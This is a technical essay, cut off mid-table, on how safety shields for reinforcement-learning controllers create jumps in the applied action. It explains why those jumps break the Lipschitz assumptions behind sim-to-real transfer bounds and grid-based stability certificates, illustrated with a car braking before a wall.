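# Lipschitz Constants of Shielded Policies and the Discontinuities That Overrides Introduce

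## Background: shields, closed loops and Lipschitz constants

A shield, or safety filter, sits between a controller and the machine it controls. It checks each action the controller proposes and changes the action if it could lead to a violation, such as a collision. Engineers mostly use shields with controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards), because such training does not guarantee safe actions, either during learning or afterwards. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024) stress in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the shield handles safety while the controller pursues its task.

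Shielding often makes the action change abruptly. A shielded car may accelerate at one position and brake a millimetre further on. Many arguments for extending a guarantee from a mathematical model to a real machine require the action to change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state. This property is Lipschitz continuity, and the multiple is the Lipschitz constant. A controller whose action jumps has no such constant, so some safety guarantees fail while others still hold, depending on what their proofs assume about the controller.

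### The closed loop and its model

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions, determines its future states. For a car on a straight road, these numbers are position and velocity. The action u is what the controller can set, such as the acceleration. The dynamics f give the next state, x' = f(x, u), and a policy π (the controller) maps each state to an action. Applying the policy's action to the dynamics at every step forms the closed loop, whose one-step map is F(x) = f(x, π(x)). Applying F repeatedly from a starting state gives a trajectory. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) uses this setting, with discrete time and no randomness, and requires every state on the trajectory to lie in a given safe set. In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change instead of the next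 state.

A safety proof needs equations that describe how the system behaves, preferably simple ones. Checking safety from every state can take computation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as Bastani notes, so the full equations of a real machine are often too complex to use. Koenighofer and colleagues compute shields from an abstract model that omits details irrelevant to safety, which for a delivery drone may include the temperature and the destination. When the equations are unavailable, a program can estimate them from data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its shield on a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction.

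A guarantee obtained this way applies to the model, and there are two main ways to extend it to the real machine. The first is to use a conformant model, one pessimistic enough to cover everything the real system might do, so that the proof applies to the machine directly. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) requires this. The second is to prove safety on a convenient model and then derive a transfer bound, which limits how far the real system can depart from that model. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (2026) does this. It starts from a policy designed on a reduced model, assumes that the reduced model's transition probabilities are Lipschitz, and bounds the chance of a violation on the full system in terms of how well an inner control loop tracks its commands. A designer who wants a given level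 of safety on the full system can impose a stricter level on the reduced model.

Neither route handles every discrepancy. Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* that a shield depends on assumptions about properties such as braking capability and tyre friction, which wear or redesign can make false. A more pessimistic model helps only up to a point, because wide error margins make the shield intervene far too often.

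### How a shield changes an action

Krasowski and colleagues sort shields by what they do with an action that fails the safety check.

- **Masking** takes the unsafe actions away before the policy chooses. With finitely many actions, the shield sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the rest so that they again sum to one.
- **Replacement** lets the policy choose freely and, if the choice fails the check, executes a different action. The substitute can be a random safe action or the output of a trusted backup policy.
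- **Projection** executes the safe action closest to the proposed one: the u that minimises ‖u − π(x)‖ among all actions verified as safe in state x.

The names for these methods vary. Koenighofer and colleagues call it pre-shielding when the shield gives the policy a list of safe actions, and post-shielding when it overwrites the policy's choice. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) contrasts switching filters, which substitute a backup action, with optimization filters, which project the policy's action, and describes the interventions of optimization filters as smoother and more gradual. In experiments on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, Krasowski and colleagues found that all three methods kept the system safe, and that replacement, which is comparatively easy to build, performed best on average over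 five learning algorithms.

Replacement by a backup policy follows a simple rule. Call a state recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, brings the system within a fixed number of steps into an invariant set, meaning a set it can then stay in for good, without leaving the safe set on the way. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a robot's state is recoverable if the robot can safely brake to a stop. Write π_nom for the nominal policy (the one that pursues the task), π_b for the backup policy and R for the set of recoverable states. The shielded policy is then

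π_sh(x) = π_nom(x) if f(x, π_nom(x)) lies in R, and π_sh(x) = π_b(x) otherwise.

The shield tests whether the nominal action would lead to a recoverable state. If so, the action is safe to take, because the backup can still take over one step later. If not, the backup takes over now, which works because the current state is recoverable. Either way the next state is recoverable, so by induction the system never leaves the safe set. Bastani's proof holds for any nominal policy, including any neural network.

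The rule applies either the nominal action π_nom(x) or the backup action π_b(x). *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calls the states where a filter leaves the nominal action alone its filter-inactive set. At the edge of that set, the applied action can jump from π_nom(x) to π_b(x). The states where it jumps make up the switching surface, and the size of the jump is the difference between the two policies' actions there. Kim and colleagues also note a drawback of the test, which is that it checks whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed and so can override a nominal policy that would have stayed safe by itself.

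### A car and a wall

For example, a car has position p in metres and velocity v in metres per second, and its acceleration is either +1 or −1 m/s². A wall stands at position P, and safety means p ≤ P. The nominal policy always accelerates, and the backup policy always brakes. The car never rolls backwards, so braking ends at a standstill.

A car braking at 1 m/s² from velocity v takes v seconds to stop and travels at v/2 on average, so its stopping distance is v²/2. If it starts braking at position p, it stops at p + v²/2. The shield therefore lets the car accelerate while p + v²/2 is below P. Once this sum reaches P, the shield brakes until the car stops. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (Platzer, 2012) states that braking keeps a car with braking power b short of a stoplight at position m if and only if v² ≤ 2b(m − p). Setting b = 1 and m = P gives the shield's test.

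The resting point p + v²/2 changes at the rate v(1 + a), where a is the acceleration. The rate is zero under braking, so a car that starts to brake on the switching surface stays on it and stops exactly at the wall. The rate is 2v under acceleration. If P = 100 and the car starts from rest at position 0, it accelerates for 10 seconds, reaches 10 m/s at the 50-metre mark, then brakes for 10 seconds and stops at 100 metres.

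A real controller reads its sensors at intervals, and then this test comes too late. Suppose it decides every 0.1 seconds and finds the car at 10 m/s with a resting point of 99.99 metres. It accelerates, and by the next decision the resting point has moved to 102 metres. Full braking from there still takes the car into the wall at 2 m/s. A sampled controller has to look one step ahead, as the switching rule above does. If τ is the time between decisions, accelerating for one more interval is safe only if

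p + v²/2 + 2τv + τ² ≤ P.

The two extra terms are the distance by which the resting point moves during the interval. They follow from Platzer's condition for a controller with a bounded reaction time, when acceleration and braking both equal 1. The article prints the remaining distance in that condition with its sign reversed. At 10 m/s and τ = 0.1, the margin is 2.01 metres. The more recent highway model in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses the same kind of timing assumption, with the car observing its surroundings at least every T seconds but not at fixed intervals. The margin moves the switching surface away from the wall but does not change the jump. It also shrinks as the car slows, so a shield that made a new decision at every sample could release the brake before the car had stopped. Rapid switching between braking and releasing is called chattering,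 and experimenters have measured it in simulation and on robots. The car in this example keeps braking until it stops.

The example also shows the effect of model error. If the real brakes deliver 0.9 m/s² instead of 1, the model and the real car differ by 0.01 m/s in velocity and half a millimetre in position after one interval of 0.1 seconds. But from 10 m/s, the real car needs 55.6 metres to stop, while the model predicts 50. Stolz and colleagues use a safety condition of the same form, distance to the obstacle minus braking distance. It includes the vehicle's mass and maximum braking force, so the shield can be updated when the brakes change. A transfer bound instead puts an upper limit on the final error that the small errors at each step can add up to, and deriving it requires knowing how strongly the closed loop magnifies a small difference.

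### Lipschitz continuity

A Lipschitz constant measures how much a function can magnify a change in its input. For the dynamics, L_x is the largest ratio of the change in the next state to the change in the present state with the action held fixed, and L_u is the largest ratio of the change in the next state to the change in the action with the present state held fixed. L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, and L_cl is that of the closed loop. The word "Lipschitz" covers several conditions of different strength.

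| Form | Condition on a function g | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global | One L gives ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y | g(x) = 3x, with L = 3 |
| Local | Every point has a neighbourhood in which some L works for all pairs | g(x) = x²: L = 20 between −10 and 10, but no L for the whole line |
| Pointwise, at x₀ | ‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ for all x near x₀ | g(x) = x·sin(1/x) with g(0) = 0: L = 1 at zero |
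| Piecewise | The domain splits into finitely many regions, and g is Lipschitz within each | g(x) = −1 below zero and +1 from zero up |

*Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers* (Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés, 2023) uses x·sin(1/x) to separate the pointwise form from the local one. Between zero and any point x, the function changes by at most |x|. Between two points near zero, no constant bounds its rate of change, because the curve's oscillations get steeper without limit as it approaches the origin. The paper traces an apparent contradiction in the literature to this difference. A theorem guaranteeing a "Lipschitz" solution used the word in the pointwise sense, while a well-known counterexample concerned the local form. The pointwise form is too weak for a transfer bound, which compares the model's state with the real one, because both states move.

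The shielded car fails even the pointwise condition on its switching surface. At 10 m/s with P = 100, the shield brakes at position 50 but lets the car accelerate one millimetre before that. The action changes by 2 over that millimetre, a ratio of 2,000 per metre, and over a thousandth of a millimetre the ratio is two million. The ratio grows without bound as the distance shrinks, so no finite L_π is large enough, even though "always accelerate" and "always brake" each have Lipschitz constant 0.

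Leobacher and Steinicke (2021), in *Exception sets of intrinsic and piecewise Lipschitz functions*, caution that "piecewise Lipschitz" has no universally accepted definition, especially in more than one dimension. Some versions divide the domain into regions with flat sides, which would exclude the car, whose switching surface is the parabola p + v²/2 = P. Leobacher and Steinicke allow much more general boundaries, including smooth curves like this one. They prove that a function that is continuous everywhere and Lipschitz away from such a boundary is Lipschitz everywhere, if distance is measured as the length of the shortest path. In a plane without obstacles, this is ordinary distance. So if a policy is Lipschitz away from the parabola, only a jump across it can prevent the policy from being Lipschitz everywhere.

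A Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The function x₁ + x₂ has constant 1 in the 1-norm (the sum of the coordinate differences), √2 in the usual Euclidean norm, and 2 in the max norm (the largest coordinate difference). The choice of norm can determine whether a bound is useful. For example, the map that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + x₂, 0.5x₂) has constant 1.5 in the 1-norm and 0.75 in the weighted norm |x₁| + 4|x₂|. Over fifty steps, the 1-norm bound allows an initial difference to grow more than 600 million times, while the weighted-norm bound guarantees that it shrinks to less than a millionth of its initial size. A theorem that relies on a Lipschitz constant should therefore specify the norm. *SPiDR* (2025), a paper on transferring safety from simulation to reality, assumes that expected future cost is Lipschitz in the state with respect to the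 1-norm.

Changing the norm cannot remove a jump, because any two norms on a space with finitely many coordinates agree up to a constant factor. A more radical redefinition of distance can remove one. Leobacher and Steinicke give a function on the plane that jumps across a half-line but is Lipschitz if distance is defined as the length of the shortest path that avoids the half-line. This is little help for a car, because when the model and the real car are on opposite sides of the switching surface, the path-length distance between them is infinite even though they may be a millimetre apart on the road.

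Lipschitz continuity matters for more than transfer bounds. Mestres and colleagues point out that in continuous time, a locally Lipschitz closed loop has exactly one solution from each starting state, at least for a short time, and that the usual proof that a safety filter keeps the system safe assumes a locally Lipschitz controller. They also describe discontinuous controllers whose closed loops have unique solutions and never leave the safe set. So a jump violates an assumption of the usual proof but does not by itself make a system unsafe. The shielded car stops at the wall every time if the model is exact. The open question is which guarantees can still be proved, despite the jump from +1 to −1, for a car that differs slightly from its model.

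## Where the controller's Lipschitz constant enters a transfer bound

A transfer bound compares two trajectories, one in the model and one on the real machine, that start in the same state and use the same policy. How far apart they can drift depends on the model error ε and the closed-loop constant L_cl. The model error limits the distance that opens up in one step when both systems are in the same state and take the same action. L_cl, the only one of the two that the policy affects, limits how much an existing distance can grow in one step.

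### The closed-loop constant and the error recursion

Take two states x and y. One step of the closed loop sends them to f(x, π(x)) and f(y, π(y)). To compare these results, insert the intermediate point f(y, π(x)), which is where y would go under x's action. Between f(x, π(x)) and the intermediate point only the state changes, so their distance is at most L_x‖x − y‖. Between the intermediate point and f(y, π(y)) only the action changes, so their distance is at most L_u‖π(x) − π(y)‖, which is at most L_u L_π‖x − y‖. The direct distance cannot exceed the sum of the two, so

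L_cl ≤ L_x + L_u L_π.

The right-hand side is the product bound.

Now let z(k) be the model's state after k steps, x(k) the machine's state, and e(k) = ‖x(k) − z(k)‖ the gap between them. Again an intermediate point helps, this time the state the model would reach from x(k). The machine's next state lies within ε of that point, because both start from x(k) with the same action. The model's own next state lies within L_cl e(k) of it, because both are outputs of the model's closed loop. Therefore

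e(k+1) ≤ L_cl e(k) + ε.

Only the model's closed-loop constant appears here, which is convenient because nobody has exact equations for the machine. If both systems start in the same state, then e(1) ≤ ε, e(2) ≤ ε(1 + L_cl), and after T steps

e(T) ≤ ε(1 + L_cl + … + L_cl^(T−1)) = ε (L_cl^T − 1)/(L_cl − 1).

When L_cl is below 1, the gap never exceeds ε/(1 − L_cl), however long the system runs. When L_cl equals 1, the bound is εT, and when L_cl is above 1, the bound grows exponentially in T.

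Both systems start in the same state, so they take the same first action, and e(1) ≤ ε holds even if the policy is discontinuous. From the second step on, the two states differ slightly, and the policy may choose different actions in them. If L_π is infinite and the action affects the next state, the product bound is infinite and does not limit e(2) or any later gap.

### From a gap to a safety margin

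The bound gives a safety guarantee if we shrink the safe set by removing every state within e(T) of its edge. If the model's trajectory stays inside the smaller set for T steps, the machine stays inside the original one. The bound on the gap never decreases from one step to the next, so e(T) covers all the earlier steps too. For the car and the wall, this means proving that the model car always stops at least e(T) short of the wall. If e(T) is so large that the smaller set is empty, the bound gives no guarantee about the machine.

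The recursion also needs a value for ε, which *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou and colleagues, 2020) computes from data. The error at a new state and action is at most the error at the nearest training point, plus the distance to that point times the Lipschitz constant of the error itself. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration, the constant is 0.19, no point lies further than 0.36 from the data, and the largest training error is 0.12, which gives an ε of about 0.19. The paper estimates the constant by sampling many slopes and fitting a distribution to the largest ones, so the estimate is at least the true constant only with a chosen probability. The calculation doesn't involve the policy, so a jump in the action leaves ε unchanged and loosens the bound only through L_cl.

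### Random dynamics

If the next state is partly random, the model and the machine each produce a probability distribution over next states. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest possible average distance between samples from one and the samples they are paired with from the other. Let ε now be the largest Wasserstein distance between the model's and the machine's next-state distributions for the same state and action, and redefine L_x and L_u using the Wasserstein distance between the model's distributions.

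We pair the machine's possible states at step k with the model's, and let w(k) be the average distance within the pairs. For a pair (x, z), the distributions of the next states are at most L_cl‖x − z‖ + ε apart. Averaging over all pairs gives w(k+1) ≤ L_cl w(k) + ε, which has the same solution as before. The policy's constant again enters through L_cl, because the policy may choose different actions for two paired states that differ slightly.

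The safety statement is weaker, because a gap that is small on average can still occasionally be large. By Markov's inequality, the chance that the gap at step k exceeds a margin r is at most w(k)/r. So the machine's chance of leaving the safe set within T steps is at most the model's chance of leaving the set shrunk by r, plus the sum of w(k)/r over the T steps. With an average gap of 0.005 at each of 50 steps and a margin of 0.5, the added term is 50 × 0.005/0.5 = 0.5. In the deterministic case, a margin of only 0.005 is enough for a gap of 0.005.

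### Why the product bound can be useless

The product bound can be very loose even when the policy is smooth. For example, the one-dimensional system x' = x + 0.1u with the policy π(x) = −2x has L_x = 1, L_u = 0.1 and L_π = 2, so the product bound on L_cl is 1.2. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives x' = 0.8x, so the true constant is 0.8. For a model error of 0.001 and 50 steps, the formula limits the gap to less than 0.005 with the true constant, but allows a gap of about 45 with 1.2.

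The difference comes from a lost sign. When the state rises by 1, the policy lowers the action by 2, which lowers the next state by 0.2. The feedback therefore cancels part of the disturbance, and the true constant is 1 − 0.2. The product bound adds the size of the two effects without regard to direction and arrives at 1 + 0.2. Other policies for the same system show how misleading this is:

| Policy | True L_cl | Largest gap after 50 steps | Product bound on L_cl | Gap it allows |
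|---|---|---|---|---|
| π(x) = 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| π(x) = −2x | 0.8 | 0.005 | 1.2 | 45 |
| π(x) = −5x | 0.5 | 0.002 | 1.5 | 1.3 million |
| π(x) = 2x | 1.2 | 45 | 1.2 | 45 |

The product bound is exact for the last policy, which drives the state away from zero, but it gives the same value for the stabilising policy −2x. The bound grows as the stabilising feedback gets stronger, so minimising it would mean switching the controller off.

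Faster sampling does not help either. If halving the time step, which gives x' = x + 0.05u, also halves the error per step, the same stretch of time takes 100 steps with a product bound of 1.1, and the allowed gap rises from 45 to 69.

For a smooth policy, bounding the closed loop as a whole can give a tighter result than bounding the dynamics and the policy separately. One can differentiate F(x) = f(x, π(x)) directly, so that terms of opposite sign can cancel, and choose a norm that suits the system. In continuous time, one-sided Lipschitz conditions serve the same purpose by tracking whether a difference grows or shrinks. A very large transfer bound is therefore weak evidence that a controller is fragile, since it may only reflect how L_cl was calculated.

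Another way to use feedback is to keep the policy away from the real state. *ADAPT* (Harrison, Garg and colleagues, 2017) runs the trained policy only in the simulator, to produce a nominal trajectory. A second controller then steers the machine along that trajectory by repeatedly solving a short-horizon optimisation problem. The paper proves that the real state stays in a tube around the nominal trajectory if the model error is bounded and the second controller has enough control authority left to make corrections. On a simulated car and a two-link robot arm, with four kinds of disturbance, this method earned 50% to 300% more average reward than running the policy directly.

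Knuth and colleagues likewise plan on the learned model and add a feedback law that brings the system back towards the plan at every step, so the gap stays near ε instead of accumulating. Their method needs at least as many controls as state variables.

In both designs the machine and the simulator follow the same plan. A jump in the policy changes that plan for both but does not make them diverge, so L_π drops out of the recursion. A shield is harder to fit into this arrangement because it has to read the machine's actual state to protect the machine. An override triggered by that state would reintroduce the jump into the real closed loop.

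### Checking a certificate on a grid

The policy's Lipschitz constant also appears in proofs that don't involve comparing two trajectories. A computer can test a condition at finitely many states, and a Lipschitz constant extends the result to the states in between.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues gave an early and influential version in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their algorithm learns a system's dynamics from data while keeping the system inside a region of attraction, an invariant set from which it converges to a goal. The proof uses a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. For a mechanical system, v is often the energy. If the policy lowers v at every step, the system converges to the goal.

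The check uses a grid on which every state has a grid point within distance τ. At each grid point x, the upper confidence limit for v at the next state must lie below v(x) − L_Δv τ, where

L_Δv = L_v L_f (L_π + 1) + L_v.

Here L_v is the Lipschitz constant of the Lyapunov function v, and L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics when state and action change together. Moving the state by τ moves the action by up to L_π τ, and the state-action pair by up to (L_π + 1)τ. The next state then moves by up to L_f (L_π + 1)τ, which changes v there by up to L_v L_f (L_π + 1)τ. The last L_v covers the change in v at the present state. The factor L_f (L_π + 1) is looser than L_x + L_u L_π. For the system x' = x + 0.1u with π(x) = −2x, L_f is 1 in the 1-norm, so L_f (L_π + 1) is 3, while L_x + L_u L_π is 1.2 and the true constant is 0.8.

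Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that every policy they consider has Lipschitz constant at most L_π, so that the closed loop remains Lipschitz. Without that restriction, L_Δv is infinite. The required margin L_Δv τ is then infinite too, and no grid is fine enough to pass the test.

The convergence argument also fails, even if some other method could check every state. For example, let x' = x + u, with π(x) = −x/2 for x ≤ 1 and π(x) = (1 − x)/2 for x > 1, so that the action jumps at x = 1. The function v(x) = x² falls at every step from every state except zero. Yet a trajectory that starts at 2 moves through 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125 and converges to 1 instead of zero. Because v never rises, the system stays inside the region where it started. The claim that the system remains in a safe region therefore still holds despite the jump, but the claim that it reaches the goal does not.

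### Supermartingale certificates

*Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) extended grid checks to neural network policies in systems with random disturbances. A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. The paper's certificate is a non-negative function V of the state whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step until the system enters a target set. Because V cannot keep falling by a fixed amount in expectation and stay non-negative, the system reaches the target with probability 1, and the expected number of steps is at most the starting value of V divided by that amount.

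One neural network represents V, and a verifier checks it on a grid. The condition at each grid point x is

E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, with K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

K multiplies out to the same expression as L_Δv. If the check fails, the verifier returns the offending states and training resumes. On a noisy inverted pendulum, a grid with spacing 0.01 was fine enough to complete the proof. To prepare the policy for verification, Lechner and colleagues had to add a training penalty to keep its Lipschitz constant within reasonable bounds.

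If L_π is infinite, so is K, and the theorem that extends the result from the grid to the whole state space no longer applies. A large finite L_π requires many more grid points, because the grid spacing must be inversely proportional to K and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If L_π is 2,000 per metre, the shielded car's ratio over one millimetre, then L_π + 1 is about a thousand times as large as it is for a policy whose constant is 1, and a grid over two state variables needs about a million times as many points.

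*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the other factors in K. It verifies reach-avoid specifications, which require that, with probability at least ρ, the system reaches a target before it enters an unsafe region. The standard certificate must be at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region. If those regions are one unit apart and ρ is 99.9999%, the certificate's Lipschitz constant L_V must be at least 999,999. Training the network to represent the logarithm of the certificate lowers that minimum to 13.8.

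Badings and colleagues also tightened the bounds on the networks' Lipschitz constants. The usual method multiplies the layers' constants, which discards signs just as the product bound does for a closed loop. For a small network in the paper, this method gives 10. Weighted norms, combined with a formula that multiplies out part of the network before taking norms, give 4, the network's exact constant. With these improvements and a grid refined only where the test fails, they verified specifications with probabilities as high as 99.9999%.

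Their constant is still K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1), and they still assume a Lipschitz policy. Local refinement does not help with a shielded policy, because a cell that contains part of the switching surface requires an infinite margin whatever its size. If the nominal and backup policies are each Lipschitz, the verifier could avoid L_π by testing both actions in every cell that the switching surface crosses. If V falls under each action throughout the cell, it does not matter which one the shield applies.

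Such a test would be legitimate because the certificate does not need a continuous policy. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) defines its certificate for any measurable policy, a weak condition that the shielded car meets. It certifies properties of infinite runs, such as "if the system enters region A infinitely often, it also enters region B infinitely often". In expectation, the certificate must fall by a fixed amount in the part of A outside B and must not rise outside both regions. It may change by any amount in B. These conditions must hold within an invariant set.

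Abate and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can produce such a function. If the reward is suitable and the expected time to reach the rewarded states is bounded, subtracting the policy's value function (its expected discounted reward from each state) from a constant gives a valid certificate. The theorem covers continuous state spaces, but the experiments use a finite grid world, where a program can check every state without a Lipschitz constant. So a policy with jumps can have a valid certificate, and the remaining difficulty is checking it over a continuum of states.

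### Recent transfer theorems

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on Lipschitz policies or on a substitute for them. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) let a simulated racing car or drone learn its own dynamics during a single run, without resets. They assume that every policy is L_π-Lipschitz and deduce that the closed loop's Lipschitz constant L is at most L_f (1 + L_π). They then define L_h = 1 + L + … + L^(h−1), the sum that multiplies ε in the error recursion. If L_π is infinite, this argument gives no finite L, and L_h gives no finite error bound for plans longer than one step.

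Their definition of a safe plan, however, contains no Lipschitz constant. It requires the plan to meet the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model consistent with the data so far. A jump in the policy therefore does not affect that definition, but it does invalidate arguments that use L_h to compare one model's predictions with another's.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* does without L_π and limits how much the policy's commands change over time. The commands, such as a pitch angle for a quadrotor, go to the inner control loop. If the policy is safe on the reduced model with probability at least 1 − δ, the full system is safe with probability at least

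1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

L measures how strongly the reduced model's transition probabilities respond to a change in the command, and e₀ is the initial tracking error. At each step, the inner loop keeps a fraction α of its tracking error and adds β times the latest change in the command. D caps the expected total of those changes. The proof compares probabilities using total variation distance, so the errors of successive steps add instead of multiplying.

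A jump in the policy adds its size to D each time the system crosses the switching surface, but this bound stays finite. Suppose L = 0.05, α and β are both 0.5, and each override changes the command by 0.2. Every switch then lowers the guaranteed safety by one percentage point. A single override is tolerable, but a shield that chatters a hundred times reduces the guarantee to zero.

The paper's quadrotor simulations varied the stiffness and damping of the inner loop, with 100 starting conditions for each setting. Violations occurred only when both were low, which supports the role of tracking quality in the bound. The evidence for D is weaker. The paper reports that the simulations could not isolate the effect of command changes, because the commands depend on how the vehicle responds.

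In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in the CARLA driving simulator and ran it on a full-size Ford van without any training on real roads. Their software converts the camera image into an overhead map of the scene, and the policy acts on that map. They assume that the policy is Lipschitz in the map, not in the vehicle's state, with constant L_π. If the real and simulated maps differ by ε_seg on average, the actions differ by at most L_π ε_seg on average, and the guaranteed reward in their theorem falls by L_r L_π ε_seg/(1 − γ), where L_r is the Lipschitz constant of the reward and γ is the discount factor. They trained with γ = 0.98, so dividing by 1 − γ multiplies L_r L_π ε_seg by 50.

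The first inequality fails if L_π is infinite. The policy could then steer differently on two maps however little they differ, so improving the image recognition would not guarantee a smaller loss. The theorem's other two terms, for errors in following the commanded path and for the shift from simulated to real observations, do not contain L_π. The guarantee concerns accumulated reward, so even a finite bound would not show that the van avoids collisions.

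The van also has a safety layer that can override the policy. It limits how far the steering command may change between control steps, and it commands full braking with the wheels straight if the van strays too far from the lane centre or an obstacle comes too close. The steering limit caps the size of jumps in steering but does not remove them, since two almost identical scenes can still produce commands at opposite ends of the permitted range. The emergency brake has no comparable limit. Huang and colleagues' theorem covers the learned policy and its camera and steering conversions, but not the safety layer.

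## How discrete actions, bang-bang control and overrides break the bound

A transfer bound needs a finite closed-loop constant, which usually comes from assuming a finite L_π. Three common designs violate this assumption: policies that choose from a finite list of actions, controllers that use only the extreme values of their inputs, and shields that override. In some systems only the bound fails, but in others a claim proved on the model is false for the machine.

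### Policies with finitely many actions

Some machines have only a few settings. In *Nonlinear model predictive control*, Rawlings (2025) mentions banks of furnaces, heaters and chillers, and simulates a car with a manual gearbox, whose controller sets the engine speed and picks one of five gears.

A policy that picks actions from a finite list is either constant or discontinuous. Suppose π is continuous, and let d be the smallest distance between two different actions on the list. Then every state has a neighbourhood in which the action differs from the action at that state by less than d, so the action is constant there. Now take a continuous path from a state x with action a to another state y. If the action changed along the path, the initial stretch with action a would have an endpoint, and every neighbourhood of that endpoint would contain both states with action a and states with some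 other action. This contradicts the fact that the action is constant near every state, so the action at y is also a.

The proof requires the state space to be connected, meaning that an unbroken path joins any two states. If the space consists of separate pieces, a continuous policy can use a different action on each piece. The car's positions and velocities form a single piece, so its only continuous policies are "always accelerate" and "always brake".

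A longer list of actions makes the jumps smaller. With 201 evenly spaced accelerations between −1 and +1, the policy can move in steps of 0.01, but L_π is still infinite.

A random policy can avoid the jump if its probability of accelerating varies smoothly with the state, and the recursion for random dynamics then works with a finite constant. A shield that masks unsafe actions reintroduces the jump. If the policy accelerates with probability 0.9 near the edge of the recoverable set and the shield sets that probability to zero beyond the edge, the probability of braking jumps from 0.1 to 1.

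### Why optimal controllers use the extremes

Even when an actuator can take any value in a range, the best policy often uses only the two ends. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard derivation. The state x changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u, with the action u between −1 and 1. This rate is affine in the action, meaning that for a given x it is a constant plus a multiple of u. The controller maximises the total over time of r(x) − c(u), a reward for the state minus a penalty for acting.

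Pontryagin's maximum principle, a central theorem of optimal control, attaches a number to each state variable. The number measures how much a small increase in that variable would add to the future total. Together these numbers form the costate λ. At every moment, the optimal action maximises

r(x) − c(u) + λ·(f(x) + g(x)u).

If acting costs nothing, u appears only in the product σu, where σ = λ·g(x). A linear function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the optimal action is +1 when σ is positive and −1 when σ is negative. This σ is the switching function. Other costs give other policies:

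| Cost of acting | Optimal action | Jumps |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 or +1, the sign of σ | One of size 2, at σ = 0 |
| \|u\|, as for fuel | −1, 0 or +1 | Two of size 1, at σ = −1 and σ = 1 |
| u², as for energy | σ/2, cut off at −1 and +1 | None as σ varies |

The car-and-wall example fits the first row if the aim is to stop at the wall as soon as possible. In that case σ is the costate of velocity, which varies at a constant rate and so changes sign at most once. The fastest trip is therefore full acceleration followed by full braking, the same 20-second trip that the shielded car makes in continuous time.

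If σ stays at zero for a while, the principle leaves the action open, and the best action may lie between the extremes. A bang-bang controller can then only approximate that action, possibly by switching infinitely often in a finite time. Seyde and colleagues note that this situation cannot arise in a controllable linear system with constant coefficients. They also found that trained agents often drift towards the extremes when free to use the whole range.

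Optimal safety controllers have the same form. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (Borquez, Peng and Bansal, 2026) describes a method that computes the states from which failure is unavoidable and a controller that keeps the system out of them. The method uses a value function V(x), such as the closest the system will come to an obstacle if it is controlled to stay as far away as possible. The optimal safety action makes V rise as fast as possible, or fall as slowly as possible, so it maximises ∇V(x)·g(x)u. This expression is linear in u, so its maximum is again at an extreme. For the moving car, V is P − p − v²/2, which decreases as the velocity rises, so the optimal safety action is full braking.

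### The yes-or-no test in a shield

The jump in the car's applied action comes from the recoverability test that chooses between its two policies, both of which are continuous. The test maps each state to pass or fail, so it too is either constant or discontinuous. Any shield that intervenes in some states but not others therefore has a discontinuous test, however smooth the two policies are. The applied action jumps wherever the test's result changes, except where the two policies agree.

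Making this test more permissive does not remove the jump. Kim and colleagues compare model predictive shielding, which uses the test, with gatekeeper, a filter that searches for the longest time the nominal policy can run before the backup must take over. Gatekeeper leaves the nominal action alone in at least as many states, but it still applies one policy or the other, so its search can only move the switching surface.

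*Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) uses a controller with a performance mode, which accepts any permitted input, and a safety mode, which takes over at the boundary of a precomputed set. The paper treats the resulting chattering as a common problem and describes a variant whose action stays continuous across the transition. Borquez and colleagues' filter can have jumps from all three sources because it overrides only when necessary, applies an optimal safety controller, and can override discrete choices, such as a walking robot's gait.

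### One step across the switch

The car shows how large the effect is. With decisions every 0.1 seconds and the wall at 100 metres, the shield lets a car at 10 m/s accelerate for one more interval only if its position is at most 47.99 metres. Put two cars on either side of that point, a millimetre apart:

| | Rear car | Front car | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
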